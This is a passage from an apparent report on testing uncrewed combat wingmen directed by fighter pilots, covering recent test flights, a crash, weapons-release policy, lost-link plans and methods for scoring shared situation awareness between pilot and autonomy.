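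General Atomics also rehearsed cockpit control with an older uncrewed jet, the MQ-20 Avenger. *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports that the F-22 pilot could change the Avenger's waypoints, order manoeuvres, send it on patrol and have it engage simulated threats. Those commands range from detailed steering to whole tasks, so the pilot has some choice about how much to delegate.

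The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes how the YFQ-44A built up to its missile firing in July. Crews first flew it with inert weapons to check its handling, then checked in a simulated environment that it carried out operators' commands precisely. Finally, it fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. A person decided on the release, and the software ran the steps of the firing. The operator was presumably not in a fighter, because no fighter pilot had yet taken control of the YFQ-44A. Crewed fighters flew beside both types that summer but did not direct them, according to Centrum.cz's *Anduril a F-22 Raptor*.

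An F-22 pilot first directed a YFQ-44A in early October. According to the official account in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026), the pilot gave high-level directives and the software worked out and flew the manoeuvres. On 26 October, several Collaborative Combat Aircraft flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI announced this in November. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* quotes the company's claim that Hivemind had also carried out the F-22 pilot's orders.

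| Flight | What a person commanded | What the software did | Workload or awareness data |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, YFQ-42A | Mission-level commands from the ground | Turned the commands into flight | None reported |
| July, YFQ-44A | The decision to release the missile | Ran the firing sequence within set limits | None reported |
| Early October, one YFQ-44A | High-level directives from an F-22 | Interpreted them and chose the manoeuvres | None reported |
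| 26 October, several aircraft | Not disclosed | Flew in formation and coordinated tactics | None reported |

The formation flight is the most relevant to fan-out and the hardest to judge. Shield AI did not specify how many aircraft or which types took part, according to UA.News' *US Air Force CCA drones fly in formation for first time*. The flight would be evidence that a pilot can treat several aircraft as one if she directed the group with a few orders, but it would be evidence only about the software if the software flew a plan loaded before take-off.

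Most recently, the YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal bay, again at a digital target, as Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

The programme has moved quickly, and these flights are good evidence that software can carry out a broad order. They are very weak evidence that the pilot understood what the software was going to do, because a successful manoeuvre looks the same from outside whether she predicted it or was surprised by it. The data link already carries every order, so the Air Force could use its logs to count, with little extra effort, how often each aircraft needed one. Those counts would replace the guesses in the fan-out table.

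### A crash just after take-off

A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, but nobody was hurt. Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that General Atomics traced the accident to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and resumed flying. Its president told Aviation Week that the glitch came from a new high-performance autopilot designed for this aircraft (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*).

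An autopilot uses weight and balance to calculate how far to move the control surfaces, so a wrong figure can make every correction too large or too small. In Penney and colleagues' terms, this was a core function. A fighter pilot directing the aircraft could have done little about a failure so close to the ground, because she would have had only seconds to act, no feel for the aircraft and no direct controls.

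As with the stuck fuel gauge on the patrol, the aircraft had wrong information about its own state. On the patrol, though, the autonomy had a second source that contradicted the gauge. An aircraft that miscalculates its own balance and can't check the result will report no fault. More communication with the pilot doesn't help if the report is wrong, so the designer needs an independent check on board. The published finding is the manufacturer's own summary, and it doesn't explain why earlier tests missed the error.

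### Wingmen in other services and countries

In December 2025 the US Navy used a virtual F/A-18 fighter to direct two real BQM-177A jets, which normally serve as targets, in defending patrol areas against two simulated opponents. Southern Maryland News Net reports that the jets followed their orders while out of sight of the remote-control operator. The test showed that the orders worked, but not how hard they would be to give in combat, because a virtual fighter can't be shot down and puts no strain on its pilot.

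Australia has tested directing an uncrewed wingman from outside the fighter. In December 2025 its MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed there, destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 missile. According to Boeing, the MQ-28 flew with an F/A-18F fighter that supplied targeting data, but an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a large radar aircraft, supervised it and authorised the shot.

That arrangement deserves more attention than it gets in the argument about ratios. An operator in the back of an E-7A doesn't have to fly. In the fan-out example, moving the job from a pilot with 40 per cent of her time free to someone with all of it free raises the number of wingmen one person can direct from two to five, with the same software. But another crew then has to share the picture, and the fighter pilot depends on wingmen that someone else is directing. Control might also pass between the operator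 and the pilot during a mission, and they would then need the same offer, acceptance and confirmation as a pilot and software.

Russia intends its S-70 Okhotnik, a heavy uncrewed jet, to work with pilots of the Su-57 fighter, according to Soha's *Máy bay không người lái 'tương lai' của Mỹ đã bị rơi*.

### Cropsey's warning

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a training and simulation conference on 1 December 2026 that what these aircraft send could overwhelm pilots. Trevithick quotes him as saying that "we risk drowning people in the data" once everything is connected. Cropsey wants a complex battle to reach the pilot as a fairly simple set of decisions, and compares this to a phone, which is very complicated inside but easy to use.

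Cropsey is right that an extra aircraft brings more sensors but the pilot's attention doesn't grow to match. The phone is a poor model for the solution, though, because its owner rarely needs to know why it did something, whereas a pilot who authorises a missile needs to know why the software classified the target as hostile. The transparency experiments suggest that removing reasons from a display makes people worse at using advice. It would be better to reduce the number of decisions the pilot has to make than the information behind each one.

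Designers have also not settled on the equipment for giving orders. Most designs so far use a tablet-like touchscreen. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a General Atomics vice president conceded that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is really hard. Interaction time includes the time spent finding the right button. If a clumsy screen raises interaction time from 15 seconds to 30, the pilot with 40 per cent of her time free can direct only 1.2 wingmen instead of two.

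Cropsey would do as much of the trial and error as possible in simulators. Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, also thinks operators need simulations and exercises to build trust (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Simulators are the right place to overload a pilot on purpose. But a simulator can make a design look better than it is, as the early test runs of Arizona State's software pilot did, so simulated wingmen need to fail and misunderstand orders as often as real ones.

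### Who may decide to fire

The pilot can hand over most mission functions whenever she chooses, but policy limits what she can do with weapons. The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Its 2023 revision requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

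The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous ones, which can select and engage targets by themselves once somebody has activated them. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some are exempt, including those that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. The patrol's jamming of a launcher's radar would probably be exempt.

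The U.S. Air Force promises stricter limits on its wingmen than the directive requires. In its July announcement, it says the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, says in the same announcement that the aircraft can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

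The two statements are compatible if the parameters are narrow. A pilot who says "fire at this aircraft within the next 30 seconds" has made the decision and left the timing to the software. If she says "fire at anything hostile in this valley for the next 20 minutes", the software chooses the target, and the weapon would count as autonomous under the directive. The promise therefore means little until somebody specifies how wide the parameters may be.

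Both the directive and the promise could change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued a new text, so a designer should check before relying on the 2023 wording.

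A revision of the military's targeting doctrine, approved in April, foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both may be accurate, since the Pentagon was describing its present systems and the doctrine covers possible future ones.

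Monitoring is a much weaker safeguard than approval for a pilot with several wingmen. If the software fires unless she objects within ten seconds, she has to be looking at the right aircraft during that time, and the queue calculation suggests she will often be busy with another. If the software has to wait for her approval, her being busy only delays the shot.

### When the link fails

An uncrewed aircraft can lose its link because of enemy jamming, a mountain in the way or a steep turn that hides an antenna. It therefore carries a plan for a lost link, typically to fly to a set point, circle and go home. This plan needs as much testing as any other function. In August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8 Fire Scout helicopter lost its link over Maryland, and a software fault kept it from following its plan. It flew into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

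In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70 drone over eastern Ukraine, and the wreckage fell on Ukrainian-held ground. The fighter apparently fired because the drone's operators had lost control of it and it was flying towards that territory.

When an uncrewed wingman loses its link to the pilot, returning home at once is the safest plan for the aircraft, but the pilot would lose her wingman every time a hill blocked the signal. Continuing the mission keeps the wingman useful, but its orders grow more out of date. A sensible compromise is to treat each function separately. The software keeps flying the aircraft and avoiding collisions, finishes any task already under way that has a fixed end, and starts nothing that depends on new information from the pilot.

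After an uncrewed aircraft with semi-autonomous weapons loses communications, the directive prohibits it from selecting and engaging targets that an operator had not already selected. This seems to allow a shot at a target the pilot chose before the link failed. The Air Force's statement that an operator keeps command "at all times" suggests otherwise, since nobody can command an aircraft that can't receive orders. Holding fire is the better default, because a pilot who has lost the link can't cancel an order to shoot if the target turns out to be friendly, as the unknown aircraft on the patrol did after six minutes.

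The pilot must also know the aircraft's plan for a lost link, because she can't ask about it once the link is down. She has to know when the plan has taken effect, which is hard to tell because a link can fail in only one direction, so that the aircraft receives her messages while she receives nothing. Computer scientists have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both ends certain that they agree.

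The fighter and the uncrewed aircraft can use a timer to detect a lost link. Each sends the other a numbered signal every second, along with the number of the last signal it received. If the numbers stop advancing for ten seconds in either direction, the aircraft that detects this treats the link as lost. The uncrewed aircraft then switches to its plan, and the pilot's display shows what it should be doing under that plan, clearly marked as a prediction.

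On the patrol, the helicopter leaves the hill at 10:48, and the jamming starts on time at 10:48:30. The link to the uncrewed aircraft goes dead at 10:48:50. At 10:49:00 the aircraft and the pilot's display both register the link as lost, and the display now predicts that the aircraft will jam until 10:49:30 and then go home. The helicopter has been in view of the quarry for 20 seconds and will be in view for 20 more. Turning back would expose it for longer, so the pilot lets it continue, and it passes out of view at 10:49:20. When the link returns at 10:49:40, the autonomy reports that the aircraft jammed for the full minute and is on its way home, where it will land with 310 pounds of fuel.

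If the link had failed at 10:47:45, before the helicopter left, the pilot would have needed to make a different decision under the same plan. The autonomy starts jamming only when the data link shows the helicopter leaving, so it would never have started. A pilot who knew this would have kept the helicopter behind the hill, but one who thought the jammer started at a set time would have sent the helicopter past the quarry unprotected.

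## Testing whether awareness is shared

A good outcome doesn't show whether the pilot and the autonomy understood the situation in the same way. After the link fails, the helicopter is equally safe behind its hill whether the pilot keeps it there because she knows the jammer won't start, or doesn't know this and stays only because she is busy with her radar.

Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, warn US Army testers that a pilot can take the right action with a completely wrong understanding of the situation, or understand the situation and take the wrong action because she has misread the rules of engagement. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. A test therefore has to measure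 awareness directly, as well as the result of the mission.

### Freezing the simulation

The best-studied method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley introduced in 1988. The pilot flies a mission in a simulator. The tester freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks her several questions, which she answers from memory. The mission then resumes. Afterwards the tester marks her answers against the simulator's record of that moment.

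The questions, or probes, come from the list of shared requirements and cover all three levels of awareness. On the patrol, the tester might ask how much fuel the uncrewed aircraft has (perception), how much longer it can stay at the bridge (comprehension) and where it will be at 10:50 (projection). *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* says that each question should be clear, relevant to the operator's awareness and easy to mark as right or wrong. The tester also has to decide in advance how much error to accept. An error of 100 pounds of fuel is five minutes of flying, which matters far more at 10:44 than at 10:10.

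*The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* describes a typical session in a flight simulator. The experimenters froze the simulation six times, for up to five minutes each, and asked 38 written questions in batches of four to eight. Participants turned away from the displays to answer, and the experimenters added up the correct answers to get one score. A designer would also want separate results for each level of situation awareness, since a pilot who reads every instrument correctly but doesn't predict what will happen next needs different help from one who overlooks the instruments.

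*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, reports the main evidence that SAGAT works. In 152 studies, researchers expected awareness to differ, for example between two displays or between novices and experts, and SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5 per cent of them. The figure was 94 per cent in the 64 studies that used the method as intended. Some of the others asked all their questions at the end or froze the simulation only once or twice.

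These percentages show how often SAGAT confirmed what researchers expected, which is weaker than showing that it was accurate. Studies that find no difference are also less likely to be published. Even so, more evidence supports freeze probes than the alternatives. In *Situation awareness measurement*, an older review, Salmon et al. found no valid and reliable technique for military command and control. A pilot directing several distant wingmen has some of the same problems as a command post, so results from a single cockpit may not carry over to that role.

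### Putting the same probes to the autonomy

At each freeze, the software can write out the values it is using, such as its current goal, its fuel estimate, its planned departure time and its record of who has each function. The tester puts these in the same form as the pilot's answers and marks them against the same correct answers. If the software has no value for an item, the tester records "don't know", which counts as wrong and never as agreement.

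The tester has to read the value that determines the software's choices. A program may keep one copy of the goal for planning and another for the display, and the two can come to differ. Changing the stored value and rerunning the software will show whether its behaviour depends on that value.

If a neural network has no labelled value for, say, the fuel margin, engineers can train a small second program to predict it from the network's internal activity. Good predictions show that the information is present in the network, but the network may not be using it. If an assistant is built on a language model, engineers should score its spoken answers separately, because the pilot will act on them even if they don't match what guides the assistant's actions.

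Humr and colleagues warned that two parties can hold the same information and interpret it differently. So if the pilot and the autonomy both answer "10:45" when asked about the departure, the tester should also ask what will happen at the bridge after that.

### Thirty probes

Suppose the tester freezes the patrol six times and puts five probes to both parties each time.

| Result | Probes out of 30 |
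|---|---|
| Both right | 18 |
| Only the pilot right | 5 |
| Only the autonomy right | 4 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 2 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 1 |

Four scores follow from these counts.

- Pilot accuracy: (18 + 5) / 30 = 77 per cent
- Autonomy accuracy: (18 + 4) / 30 = 73 per cent
- Agreement: (18 + 2) / 30 = 67 per cent
- Accurate shared awareness: 18 / 30 = 60 per cent

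Agreement alone is misleading because it counts the two shared errors in the pair's favour. A much worse pair that was right together on ten probes and wrong together on another ten would also score 67 per cent.

Designers could also raise agreement to 100 per cent, without making anybody better informed, by programming the autonomy to copy the pilot's answers. Even accurate shared awareness would rise, to 77 per cent, because the autonomy would be right whenever the pilot was. But shared errors would increase from two to seven, and the pair would lose the four correct answers that only the autonomy had. Testers should therefore report all five counts.

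Shared errors are hard to catch because nobody in flight has the correct answers to check against. Software that compared the pilot's picture of the situation with the machine's could flag the ten probes on which they differ, and the pilot could investigate those. But it could not distinguish the two shared errors from the 18 correct answers, because pilot and machine agree in both cases.

Shared errors often have a common cause, such as one faulty sensor, an old map or a mistaken briefing. If the uncrewed aircraft on the patrol had carried no flow meter, pilot and machine would both have relied on the stuck fuel gauge at 10:00, and each would have confirmed the other's mistake. The tester also needs an independent source, because marking the answers against the map loaded into the autonomy would score a shared map error as correct.

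It's also unclear how much of the 60 per cent comes from sharing. If pilot and machine had assessed the situation independently, they would both have been right on about 56 per cent of the probes (0.77 × 0.73). A better comparison would be to fly the same mission with the autonomy's messages to the pilot switched off and see how far the score falls.

Thirty probes are too few to detect a small change. Even if the answers were independent, the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 per cent. They aren't, because one wrong belief can spoil several answers, as happened with the fuel gauge. A serious test would need many pilots and flights.

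### Probes in flight, ratings and planted disruptions

Testers cannot freeze a real aircraft to question the pilot, but with the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) they can ask similar questions while she keeps working. She first receives a prompt to check whether she is ready, and the question appears when she accepts. Testers record whether she answers correctly and, if so, how long she took. The delay before she accepts is also a measure of her workload.

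The weakness of SPAM is that the pilot will tend to accept a question when she has time, which is when her awareness is likely to be best. Roth and colleagues describe an Army programme in which expert observers saw participants miss threats, as well as messages that an asset was under fire. Neither SPAM nor the participants' own ratings had picked up these lapses. A less artificial method is to have someone playing the commander radio the pilot for her assessment. The same person can send the question to the autonomy over the data link.

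In a self-rating, the pilot rates her own awareness. Endsley compared self-ratings with direct measures and concluded that self-ratings mostly show how confident people are. She had an interest in the result because she invented SAGAT, a direct measure, but it's hard to see how a pilot could rate her ignorance of something she hasn't noticed. Confidence is still worth recording for each probe, because a pilot who is sure of a wrong answer won't check it. If the autonomy also reports high confidence in that answer, neither has a reason to recheck it.

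Eye tracking has a similar limit. Roth and colleagues point out that it can show that a pilot looked at the fuel figure, but not that she understood it. Physiological sensors did poorly at predicting comprehension in 2025, so they can't yet supply the missing evidence.

Testers can also disrupt the mission and measure how the pilot and machine recover. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021) describes Jamie Gorman and colleagues' method of tracking the human and machine parts of a system before, during and after a disturbance. The tester can record whether the pilot or the machine detected the problem, whether one alerted the other, and how long they took to restore a workable plan. This requires no access to the software's internal state and also works in a real aircraft.

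There is less evidence for such measures than for freeze probes. The National Academies call this line of work promising but want more research to validate it. Measures of teamwork also rely more on the pattern of messages than on their content, so a pair that quickly exchanged wrong information could score well. A pair can also recover from a disruption by luck. It therefore makes sense to introduce the disruption and then freeze the simulation to find out what each party thought had happened.

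### A scenario for each operation

The table gives one test, based on the patrol, for each of the four operations that flexible autonomy depends on. The limits are invented, but a real tester could take them from the mission's timeline in the same way.

| Operation | What the tester does | Pass | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal alignment | Changes the orders from the convoy to the launcher, and makes the software reject the pilot's first entry | After 30 seconds, both rank the launcher first, or both report that the old goal is still active | The pilot waits for pictures of the wood while the aircraft circles the bridge |
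| Function allocation | Blocks the message confirming that the pilot has taken back the pictures | After 15 seconds, each picture has one owner, and both name the same one | Both are checking the same picture, or nobody is checking it |
| Decision communication | Has the helicopter's crew ask the pilot by radio for a five-minute delay, which she grants | Before 10:45, both expect the helicopter at 10:49 | The uncrewed aircraft turns for home at 10:45 |
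| Task alignment | Holds the helicopter for 20 seconds after the pilot sends it | The jamming covers the whole pass, and both give the correct start and end times | The jamming stops while the helicopter is still in view |

A run should pass only if both the actions and the answers are right. If the uncrewed aircraft stayed past 10:45 because of a software fault, the helicopter might be safe, but the decision would not have reached the autonomy.

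The questions can spoil a run. A pilot who hears "Who is checking picture nine?" will suspect that something is wrong with picture nine. The tester should therefore mix in questions about ordinary matters and freeze the run only after the deadline for the pass. Some runs should contain no disruption. Otherwise the pilots will learn to expect one and check everything, which they wouldn't do on a real patrol. The tester also needs these runs to find out how often the system raises false alarms.

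### Why nobody can test every state

The US Air Force report points out that autonomous software has too many possible states, and combinations of states, for anyone to test them all. Suppose the patrol has 20 conditions that can each be true or false, such as "the gauge is stuck" or "there is cloud over the quarry". They can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or just over a million. At ten minutes a run, testing each combination once with a pilot would take about 20 years without a break. Ten more conditions would make it about 20,000 years, even without varying the order and timing of events.

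Testers can do much better than picking runs at random, because eight well-chosen runs can cover every pair of the 20 conditions in all four combinations of true and false. Those runs could still miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, such as a stuck gauge, cloud and a late helicopter. Computers can search many more combinations without a pilot for the boundary where the software starts to fail, and testers can then put pilots into cases near that boundary.

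If a pilot and machine pass 300 runs without a failure, their true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 100, because the usual 95 per cent upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. That limit only applies to situations like the ones in the sample.

### Software that changes after the test

A test result applies only to the software version the pilots flew with. Retraining a neural network to recognise launchers better can also change how it classifies other vehicles. The pilots' expectations go out of date too when the software changes. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in experiments that updating an AI to be more accurate could make the team of person and AI perform worse, because people had learned when to trust the old version and the new one made different mistakes.

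The US Air Force report says that if software keeps learning in service, two aircraft of the same type may learn different things, so a pilot can't use her experience with one to predict the other. But if engineers freeze the software after training, the report says, it can't adapt to a changing world and may be as brittle as older automation.

For a wingman, it seems better to keep the software fixed in flight and retrain it on the ground in numbered versions. Testers can then replay every recorded simulator freeze through the new version overnight, without a pilot, and list the answers that have changed. Pilots would fly only the missions in which the changes affect what they see or do. This saves a lot of simulator time, but the replay can't find changes in situations nobody has recorded.

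The National Academies call for tests with users before each software update, especially if the update changes what the display shows or how the system behaves. The Department of Defense usually runs developmental tests, then operational tests. The National Academies consider this sequence reasonable for software that behaves consistently but inadequate for AI that developers constantly update.

Software can also become less reliable without changing. A network trained on pictures from one region may do badly in another, a problem engineers call concept drift. In 2021 the committee found that the department had no regular check for this and no way of telling operators how well a system suited the problem at hand. The committee wanted a dedicated workforce to maintain AI, much as mechanics maintain aircraft, and a central, routinely analysed record of unexpected behaviour.

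### The gaps of 2021 and the work since

The National Academies wrote their report for the Air Force Research Laboratory. Endsley chaired the committee, and Cooke, Cummings and Miller were among its members. The report is a good guide to what specialists thought, but it doesn't independently confirm their earlier work.

The committee considered measures of situation awareness mature and well validated, but was less satisfied with other measures. Researchers had produced many rival measures of trust, people's mental models and the quality of explanations, without establishing which were reliable. Testers lacked practical ways to measure how far AI biases a person's decisions. Measures of how a team copes with the unexpected were at an early stage. Nobody knew which signals from the software to use for real-time measurement, or how to infer the state of the team from them.

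The committee also asked for research on how much shared awareness people and AI need, and how this depends on the task and on whether functions move between them. Without an answer, a tester can say that one design scores 60 per cent and another 70, but not whether either is safe. The pass mark has to be based on the mission, because a single error about who is checking a picture may be tolerable, while one about the jammer may not be.

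The report also describes an AI system for detecting eye disease in diabetics that was about as accurate as human specialists in controlled tests. It proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of conditions that its developers discovered only there. Testing a wingman only in a simulator with perfect weather and a link that never drops could miss problems in the same way.

Research since then has advanced the measurement of people's awareness more than the comparison of people with software. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) set out to give military testers a common definition and model of one person's awareness. It predicts that AI will make awareness both harder and more important to measure, and treats standards for the individual operator as the necessary first step. Of the two 2026 reviews, *Measuring Situation Awareness* supports the use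 of freeze probes, and *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* supports the view that awareness matters to performance. Both concern human awareness, so neither provides a tested way to score a pilot and an autonomous system together.

Scoring the pair as described here is a reasonable extension of a validated method, but the extension still needs to be validated. Testers could start by checking whether accurate shared awareness predicts the success of later missions better than the pilot's accuracy alone. If it doesn't, the extra work of reading the software's state would be hard to justify.

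### What joint training can repair

The US Air Force report recommends extensive joint training of pilots and autonomy, in normal conditions and outside the range the software was designed for. The pilot should learn the software's limits and the behaviour that shows it is approaching them. If the software can assess the pilot, it can also learn what to expect of her, such as how long she takes to check a picture.

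The National Academies discuss three established ways to train human teams. Procedural training repeats the standard way of doing a task. Cross-training teaches each member the others' jobs. Perturbation training deliberately disrupts the task so that the team has to find new ways to coordinate, and in some direct comparisons it worked better than cross-training. The committee thought perturbation training might suit human-AI teams, which need to practise with AI that is sometimes wrong, but found no training resources designed for such teams.

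Perturbation training looks like the best match for flexible autonomy, because a pilot who has only seen smooth handovers won't have practised recovering from a bad one. But most of the evidence comes from human teams, and a human teammate can learn from a confusing exchange, whereas software that doesn't learn will repeat the same behaviour.

Joint training can also correct expectations. The committee cites research in which people often wanted autonomous teammates to be at least as good as human ones, a standard the systems could not yet meet. A pilot would probably learn more from a few hours of watching the software miss launchers under trees than from a warning in a manual.

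But the committee also insists that training can never replace proper design and testing. The 12 probes that one or both members of the pair got wrong would show why if the tester traced each error to its cause.

| Result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the autonomy right (4) | The pilot misread a display on three and had no display for one | Training for three, a new display for one |
| Only the pilot right (5) | She hadn't entered a decision on two; the software couldn't represent the item on three | Training for two, new software for three |
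| Both wrong, same answer (2) | Both used the same outdated map | A new map and an independent check |
| Both wrong, different answers (1) | The sensor gave no usable reading | A better sensor |

Perfect training would repair only five of the 12, raising accurate shared awareness from 60 to 77 per cent. Training may not fix even the two unentered decisions, because the pilot is most likely to forget an entry when she is busiest.

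Trainers should reserve some disruptions for the test. A pilot who has practised with a blocked confirmation message ten times will handle it well in the test, but that doesn't show how she would handle a fault she has never seen.
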